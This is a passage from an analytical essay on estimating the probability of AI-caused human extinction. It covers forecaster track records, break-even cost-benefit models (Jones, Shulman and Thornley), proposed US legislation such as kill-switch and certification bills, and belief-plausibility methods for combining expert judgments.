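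The more serious problem is that such a test uses other events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the forecast, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings. Similarly, a person might give sensible odds on bank failures and volcanic eruptions but wild odds on AI. Testing forecasters on a thousand rare events could reveal a general tendency to exaggerate, but it couldn't show that an estimate of extinction risk is right.

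Statisticians face a milder version of this problem with extreme weather. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that pass the standard calibration tests but are unreliable for extremes. It proposes separate tests for extremes and tries them on weather data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses penalizing this failure in the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a good overall score can hide bad forecasts of rare events, but they are wrong to treat the fault as unmeasurable. However, extreme weather recurs, so forecasts of it can be checked against repeated outcomes, which is impossible for human extinction.

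The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known outcomes by then. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so the track records don't help anyone choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who must choose to prefer the superforecasters because earlier research found that superforecasters outperform subject experts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions.

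But 38 questions is a small sample. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed with others whose answers contained random errors. One whose answers were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. A real link between accuracy and views on extinction could easily go unnoticed in so little data.

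### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, mainly because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that will readily believe it could end badly. They add that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Some hobbyist forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about extinction. Averaging forecasts can't remove a bias that the forecasters share.

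Modesty can push estimates up as well. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He reasons that ruling it out with 99% confidence would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. He mistakenly treated his ignorance as a reason for a middling number, although people can know very little about something and still know that it is rare.

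Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so severely that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to report the higher end of the range. Suppose someone thinks the true chance could equally well be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in ten. The middle value is 0.01%, but the forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the average, which is about 3.3%. Reporting the average is hardly a bias, though, because a person with those beliefs who had to bet on the event should also treat its chance as 3.3%. The one-in-ten possibility accounts for nearly all of the danger.

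Because the results would take so long to arrive, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will stay close to the medians already published. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This fits the suspicion that high estimates come from people who are out of touch with other opinions. It is weak evidence about AI itself, since someone who predicts opinions well may still be wrong about AI.

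The essay mentions reasons the estimates might be too low only in a footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor find them less persuasive and leave them out, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

The best-documented forecasting error is underestimating the speed of AI progress. For four questions about AI's scores in mathematics and other tests, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI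 forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but forecasters who underestimate its speed may still overestimate the danger.

Past survival may also be misleading. Rowe and Beard describe an "anthropic shadow", in which the historical record understates catastrophes that leave no observers. Only survivors can consult the record, so nobody will ever find in it a technology that killed everyone. This weakens one of the sceptics' favourite reference classes, but doesn't show how dangerous any particular technology is.

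Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument can produce an estimate that is too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had a 50% chance at each of six stages. As titotal notes, the stages were probably related, since a candidate who survives the early ones is likely to be strong in the later ones. The steps from powerful AI to extinction may be related in the same way. titotal also lists normalcy bias, the tendency to expect that the future will resemble the present, and the wish to avoid distressing information. Nobody has measured how much any of these effects changes extinction forecasts, so there is no sound way to adjust an estimate of 10% up or down.

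### What forecasters can answer for

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". A reader who accepted most of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether they expect a large or trivial increase, or check later whether they changed their minds. Vague words such as "negligible" also hide disagreement.

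Comparing numerical estimates can also help show why people disagree. Suppose an AI system shuts down a national power grid. Someone whose estimate of extinction jumps from 0.1% to 2% had evidently thought such events very unlikely, while someone who stays near 10% had probably expected them. The comparison gives them something specific to argue about, even if neither figure is a reliable measurement.

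Rowe and Beard add that how accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. Setting an insurance premium takes a precise probability, but an official deciding which of two dangers to study first only needs to know which is more likely. Even a very wide range can be informative. One estimate they cite puts the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. They argue that the high upper end is a reason for officials to pay attention to this estimate despite its vagueness.

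Narayanan and Kapoor answer that officials rarely use the numbers so carefully. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Khan's "optimistic" 15% as an example, and would prefer a plain statement of concern. This is a strong objection to percentages in speeches and headlines. It has less force against a forecast published with its reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for that openness.

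The two sides disagree least about forecasts of smaller events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects because the outcomes are known within a few years, so forecasters can build a track record. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares predictions from two public forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, for disasters that cause at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard tracks several levels of harm, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Its expert panel also forecasts losses from cybercrime. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses, which may provide some information about larger ones.

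Scoring such forecasts depends on clear definitions. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. The Delphi study's five-year forecasts run until around the end of 2030, but they apply only if no new protections are introduced. If governments pass strong laws before then and no catastrophe follows, the experts can say that this condition was not met.

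Forecasters with a good record on small harms may not do as well on large ones. An AI model that helps criminals steal a billion dollars is doing what its users want, whereas the extinction scenarios mostly involve systems that nobody controls. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues that successful predictions of AI progress largely describe what AI companies already plan to build with trillions of dollars, which makes them closer to "design documents" than forecasts. On that view, a correct prediction shows that the forecaster knew the companies' plans, but not that the forecaster can tell whether the result will be dangerous.

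Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and he thinks the main thing left to study is how well they do on less usual ones. More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, which will give a better idea of whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years tend to hold any particular view of extinction risk. The results may not change many minds. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and concerned forecasters together, it found that near-term evidence could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between them.

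## When a different probability would change the decision

New evidence is unlikely to resolve the dispute soon, so it matters whether the disagreement affects what a government should do. Disagreements about odds often do not change the decision. Two people who put the chance of rain at 60% and 90% will both take an umbrella.

A *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe above which a given measure is worth its cost. Suppose a $2,000 sprinkler system would halve the damage from a fire that would otherwise destroy a $400,000 house. It would save $200,000 in a fire, so it is worth buying if the chance of a fire is above 1% ($2,000 ÷ $200,000). Owners who put that chance at 2% and 20% should both buy the system, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but an owner who puts it at 0.5% should not. In general, a measure that costs C and removes a fraction f of the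 risk of a loss L breaks even at a probability of C ÷ (f × L).

The fraction of the risk that an action removes, f, matters as much as the probability of extinction. A pessimist might put that probability at 90% but think the problem is so nearly hopeless that safety research would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points. An optimist might put it at 1% and think the same research would lower it by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.8%. The optimist should be willing to pay 20 times as much for the research, despite being far less worried. The pessimist may have good reason to want some other measure, such as a ban.

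### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Economists use the *value of a statistical life* to compare a risk of death with a sum of money. They estimate it from the choices people make about small risks, such as demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs or paying for smoke alarms. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use roughly that figure when they assess safety rules.

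In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the figure of $10 million per life to extinction. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though few people would call that response ideal.

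The model describes one representative person and a period of danger that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), and otherwise life goes on. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. Spending more on safety means consuming less now for a better chance of survival. The best amount to spend is the one at which another dollar would lower the risk just enough to make up for the lost consumption.

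The answer depends on how the risk responds to spending. Jones assumes that

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α controls how quickly spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no amount of money could bring the risk below 0.5%. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The value of an average American's remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption, or about 120 times after ten years of ageing and discounting.

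With these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. The calculation does not include any value for future generations.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. In 33.1% of the runs the best amount to spend was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In 65.1% it was at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year according to an article about the research for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026).

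### The risk at which spending breaks even

The zero-spending runs show that the model has a break-even probability, and Jones's paper gives a condition for finding it. Spending nothing is best when

ξ*T* × φδ₀ × 120 < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and *T* is the length of the period in years. The baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120 × δ₀, or 300δ₀. The break-even risk is therefore one in 300, or about 0.33%. The condition uses an approximation for how quickly spending works, and the exact formula gives 0.24%.

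On these figures, much of the dispute about extinction would not affect whether a government should spend money. People who put the risk at 0.5% and 10% would disagree about how much to spend, but both would want a very large programme, while someone who put it at 0.1% would want none.

However, the spending recommended in the model costs about four times what it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses about 1.6 years' worth of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. The rest of life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth 0.33% of 120, or about 0.4 of a year's consumption. The model treats GDP and consumption as equal, so the two amounts can be compared directly. The paper's introduction suggests a more modest figure of 5 to 10% of income a year, which could be appropriate for avoiding a 1% risk, before any allowance for how well the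 spending works.

The mismatch seems to arise because the equation counts the ten years of spending as a single unit of consumption but values the rest of life year by year. Counting the cost of all ten years raises the break-even risk tenfold, from 0.24% to 2.4%. At a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend is then zero. The recommendation of 15.8% of GDP applies to a risk of 10%, and 8.3% to a risk of 5%. Well over a third of the simulations would also end with no spending.

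The next table gives the break-even risk under some of the other assumptions Jones considers, using the exact formula.

| Assumption changed from the baseline | Break-even risk, published model | Break-even risk, counting all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 0.10% | 1.0% |
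| A life is worth $5 million | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| One future generation also counts | 0.06% | 0.6% |

These are risks over about ten years, whereas most published estimates run to 2100 or have no deadline. Spread evenly over the decades, the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022 for extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.4% a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% already covers a single decade. Under the published model, Hubinger's and the experts' estimates would justify spending, but the superforecasters' would not. If all ten years are counted, only Hubinger's would. Spreading the risk evenly is a crude assumption, since the danger may be concentrated in the years around the arrival of superintelligence.

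The dispute matters a great deal for the programme in Jones's baseline, because the corrected break-even risk falls in the middle of the disputed range. The baseline also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower a 1% risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the same money removed risk ten times as fast, the break-even risk would fall back to 0.24%, and people who put the risk at 0.5% and people who put it at 10% would again agree that some spending was worthwhile.

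### Ranking measures by cost

Cheaper programmes may well do better per dollar. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

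Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. With a world population below nine billion, an American's chance of dying in one would be at least 5/9. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would then save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

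If a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, another measure that costs $10 billion has to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 points, or one in 65,000, to break even.

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, listed five measures that Congress should take. Khanna's post merged Coxon and Hubinger into one person, a lead safety researcher who had resigned and given a 10% chance of extinction. The measures were:

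- a federal agency for AI, like those for nuclear power and aircraft
- certification before release, covering containment, kill switches and human permission for a system to rewrite itself
- liability for AI agents on the open internet, with compulsory insurance
- criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models
- oversight hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers

Hearings and whistleblower protection are the cheapest of these. Even if they cost $10 million, they would only need to lower the risk by about one in 65 million to justify the cost. They might do little to reduce the risk directly, but Congress could learn from them whether the more expensive measures are necessary. An agency would cost more. At $1 billion a year, its spending would reach the $10 billion in the example above after ten years.

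It is harder to say how much the case for liability and insurance rules depends on the probability of extinction. Much of what companies paid would compensate people who already bear the cost of accidents, so it would not be a new cost to society. Insurance also encourages caution, because careful companies can expect lower premiums. But no insurer could pay claims after human extinction, and the threat of a lawsuit would not further deter a company that expected extinction. These rules would mainly prevent smaller disasters, and would reduce extinction risk only where the same precautions help against both.

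Certification could be the most expensive of the five because of the delay it causes. If AI were adding 1% to US GDP, a three-month delay would cost about $78 billion. The criminal penalties would mostly enforce certification, so their cost and benefit depend on what certification requires. Narrow rules keep the cost down. In July, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would cover only companies with at least $500 million in related revenue, and only AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing.

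The next table applies Shulman and Thornley's prices to these examples. The costs are illustrative, and the last two columns assume a measure removes a tenth or a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size.

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Necessary reduction, in percentage points | Break-even risk if it removes a tenth | Break-even risk if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and whistleblower protection | $10 million | 0.0000015 | 0.000015% | 0.00015% |
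| Federal agency | $10 billion | 0.0015 | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| Certification that delays AI by three months | $78 billion | 0.012 | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Safety spending of 1% of GDP a year | $3.1 trillion | 0.48 | 4.8% | 48% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% a decade should support the hearings in either case, and the agency if it removes a tenth of the risk but not if it removes a hundredth. Whether the estimate is 0.5% or 10% doesn't change the decision on the hearings or the agency, but it does change whether spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile, even if that spending works well.

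Khanna's later proposal, the Human Control Over AI Act, goes further. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would also ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. How burdensome this is depends mostly on how long that takes. A wait of a few months might resemble ordinary certification, but if the agency never approved anything, the ban would be close to a halt. Sanders's ban on superintelligence would make part of the halt permanent. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that his bill would also create a cabinet department to police the industry.

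### What a halt would give up

The main cost of a halt is the benefit that people would have gained from the AI they didn't build. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper that a journal published in 2024, asks how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. It compares a world without advanced AI, where the economy grows by 2% a year, with one where AI raises growth to 10% but first carries a single risk of killing everyone. Going ahead is worthwhile if the risk is below

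δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with successful AI).

If success would make the future 5% better, for example, the break-even probability of extinction, δ*, is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. Above that, a permanent halt is the better choice.

How much better a richer future would be depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A second pair of shoes helps someone a lot, but a hundredth hardly helps at all. Economists describe this with a number, γ, which is higher when the value falls faster. The table gives the cutoffs for three values of γ.

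| Value of γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | Growth of 10%, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At the higher values of γ, even infinite consumption wouldn't justify much risk, because satisfaction has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer lives would justify much more. Jones assumes that people could expect to live 100 years without AI, and that AI might raise this to 200. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, and they directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe.

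The break-even probability for a halt therefore runs from about 2% to more than 50%, leaving aside cases that assume infinite consumption. The disputed estimates cover much the same range. The 2023 survey's median answer of 5% would narrowly favour a halt if γ is 2 and AI brings only faster growth, but not if AI also doubles life expectancy. Irving's 50% would favour a halt in most of these cases, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would favour it in none of them. The decision depends heavily on the probability, although people would also have to agree about what AI could do for medicine.

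Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations (Stanford GSB, 2024). In the model, a halt removes the entire risk. But if other countries kept building AI, a country that stopped would give up benefits and still face much of the danger, so the break-even probability would be higher.

Longer lives could push the cutoff higher. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Suppose people now have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence would increase expected years of life if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

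The calculation is correct, but it only adds up expected years of life. By the same reasoning, killing 97% of people would be acceptable if the surviving 3% could each live for 1,400 years. Most people would be appalled by that exchange. They might also refuse to risk the 40 years they expect to live for a small chance of a much longer life. Bostrom considers such caution in later versions of the model, where it makes the best delay longer.

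The 97% figure also comes from comparing going ahead immediately with never going ahead. When Bostrom allows for delay, with safety improving over time, the best choice is often to wait, typically for less than ten years and sometimes only for months. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 62 million would die during a one-year delay, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, a one-year pause saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

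That is a demanding requirement for someone who puts the total risk at 0.5%, since no pause could lower it by more than that. Someone who puts it at 10% has to believe that a year of safety research would remove about a thirteenth of the danger. A pause could also fail to reduce the risk or even increase it, and Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm than good. These models are also easy to get wrong. Houlden extended Jones's model to pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension*, but a coding error hid the fact that, under some assumptions, the model favored pausing over not pausing. The error was corrected in August 2025.

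### When the effectiveness figures are also guesses

A sceptic can object that break-even calculations replace one made-up number with another. Nobody has measured how much an agency or a research programme would lower the chance of extinction. In Jones's simulations, the share of the risk that spending could remove ranges from none to all. Shulman and Thornley say their 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgment. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what people know about this one, and they find it plausible that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

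Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least 0.1 points from the same sum, 22 times as much, and consider 0.5 points a better estimate. Their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where the first measures may be easier to find. Still, a government could accept one paper's estimates of the risk and reach the opposite decision by using the other paper's estimate of how much spending reduces it.

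The calculation is still useful because it gives people a specific claim to argue about. To reject a $10 billion agency at these prices, a critic has to believe it would lower the risk by less than one in 65,000. A supporter of spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years has to argue that it would lower the risk by about half a percentage point. Many people could judge one of those claims without their own p(doom).

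Some measures are also worth their cost for reasons other than preventing extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics on that scale have happened about once a century, so this argument relies on past cases rather than an estimate of extinction risk. Containment rules for AI might likewise recover part of their cost by preventing ordinary hacking, and only the rest would then need to be justified by the disputed risk.

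Break-even calculations help less when people disagree about whether a measure would reduce the risk at all. Strict licensing, for example, might leave the technology to careful companies, or it might send development to countries with weaker rules. If a measure is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is zero whatever the starting risk, so a higher p(doom) makes the measure more important to get right without strengthening the case for adopting it.

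The value of a statistical life is also uncertain for large risks. Agencies derive it from small risks, often around one in 10,000, and people's willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death might not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful. Affordability is much less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years.

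### Pascal's wager

A different objection is that a large enough loss can justify almost anything. In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if God probably doesn't exist, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics of *Pascal's wager* reply that anyone could demand obedience by promising a big enough reward. The same worry applies to extinction if the loss includes everyone who might ever live.

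In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that advanced technology could one day support a very large number of people living happy lives across the reachable universe. He concludes that a standard utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should put safety ahead of speed in developing that technology, because what matters most is that this future eventually happens. If a trillion people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 1,000 lives in expectation. With a quadrillion people it would save a million, so people can justify larger sacrifices by assuming a larger future.

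Expected-value reasoning offers two replies to the worry that a tiny chance of preventing extinction could justify a ban. First, if a one-in-a-billion chance that the ban prevents extinction counts, so does a one-in-a-billion chance that it causes extinction, for instance by leaving the technology to a more reckless government. Second, if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, the stakes are lower, because surviving this century gains fewer expected future lives than the largest estimates suggest. But these replies only help someone who can estimate such tiny probabilities, which nobody can do reliably.

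Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving out future generations. They accept that the argument from future lives goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for more protection. Voters would not support that for long. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, already a standard tool of US regulation, can justify much more spending than governments now undertake. About 80% of the years of life their programme would save belong to Americans who are already alive. The benefit from those years alone is $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost.

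Limiting the stakes in this way restricts what a tiny probability can justify. At the values Shulman and Thornley use, lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth about $650,000 to the United States, which would pay for a small study but wouldn't justify halting an industry. Their reply therefore answers the charge of Pascal's wager well. It doesn't show that any particular AI measure is worth its cost, which depends on how much the measure would lower the risk.

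Leaving out future generations may seem to miss what is distinctive about extinction. Jones notes in an earlier paper that its model treats a certainty that 10% of people will die the same as a 10% chance that everyone will, though many people think extinction is worse. Shulman and Thornley allow for this by including what citizens would pay to protect humanity's long-term future. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors might rebuild after a catastrophe. That budget would depend on how much living people care about the future, not on how many people might live in it.

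## Ways to decide without a single probability

A break-even probability is useful only to someone with a risk estimate to compare it with. Officials who trust none of the published estimates still have to choose a policy, even if that policy is to wait. They can describe their uncertainty more precisely than a single percentage allows, or use a decision rule that doesn't need probabilities.

### Belief and plausibility

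Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts who give a p(doom) combine several different answers into one number. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. A gambler has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but the three she hasn't seen could have anything on them.

Her *belief* in a star is 1/6, because she knows that one of the six sides has a star. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because she has ruled out only the two sides she knows are blank. If she has to give a probability, she might say 1/3, since one of the three sides she has seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is her ignorance. Once she has seen every side, all three numbers are equal.

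Belief therefore measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence fails to rule it out. To apply them to AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share for catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance. To calculate a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and divides the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it. For the die, this is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 2/6), or 1/3.

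On this account, an expert with a p(doom) of 25% might mean that the evidence is complete and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Plausibility is then also 25%. But another expert could also reach 25% with 0.1% of evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Because so little evidence counts against catastrophe, its plausibility is then 99.7%. A legislator who hears "25%" from both experts cannot tell these cases apart.

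Lohn applies the same arithmetic to the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, taking the concerned group's probability as 25% and the sceptics' as 0.1%. The first figure is 250 times the second, yet both groups could hold the same belief in catastrophe.

| Group | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
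| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example the groups agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these figures. The reasons they gave suggest their beliefs did differ. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

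The example also depends on how Lohn turns evidence into a probability. Lohn's method leaves out ignorance, so very little evidence can determine the answer, and the concerned group's 25% comes from just 0.2% of the total. Another reasonable method would split the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The sceptics' probability would then be about 25% and the concerned group's about 50%, so a 250-fold gap would shrink to a factor of two with no change in either group's view of the evidence.

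Lohn advises policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They can do this without any of the arithmetic above.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. Before combining their views, an analyst has to know whether the remaining 85% and 80% are confidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe or only ignorance. Lohn illustrates ignorance with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a colonel of murder. Her testimony supports 80% belief in his guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right man.

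If both experts are ignorant about the rest, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, so its plausibility is 100%. Their two weak warnings combine into a belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%, which is higher than either expert's belief alone.

The result is very different if the 85% and 80% are evidence that no catastrophe will occur. The experts then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's to safety.

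*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so belief in catastrophe is 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2%. No ignorance remains, so plausibility is also 4.2%. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 3% but plausibility rises to 32%. Analysts who had interviewed the same two people could therefore tell a minister that catastrophe is 4% plausible or 32% plausible, depending on which rule they used.

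| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

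Dempster's rule makes sense when the sources are sound, because two sound sources can't contradict each other and the analyst can discard the cases in which they do. Yager's rule makes more sense when a contradiction suggests that at least one expert doesn't know the answer. The choice matters a great deal when the experts conflict strongly, but it makes little difference in the last two rows, where they mostly agree.

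The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites among the critics, devised a well-known example of how Dempster's rule can fail. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis they share, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns a belief of 0.01% to the tumour and the other 99.99% to ignorance. The example is a serious warning against using Dempster's rule in a dispute as polarised as the one over AI.

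Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts have mostly read the same papers and used the same models, so counting their views as separate evidence would exaggerate what they know. When experts share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives a belief of 5.2%, between their individual figures of 4.5% and 6%.

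Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always the right one. The method still involves guesswork because experts have to put numbers on how much evidence they have. Those numbers could even be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice giving. Lohn defends the approach mainly as a way to think and communicate about ignorance.

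### Aliens and other plausible threats

Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to policy is that it is high whenever there is little evidence against something, which is true of many things nobody should worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecast of an alien landing within ten years is an example.

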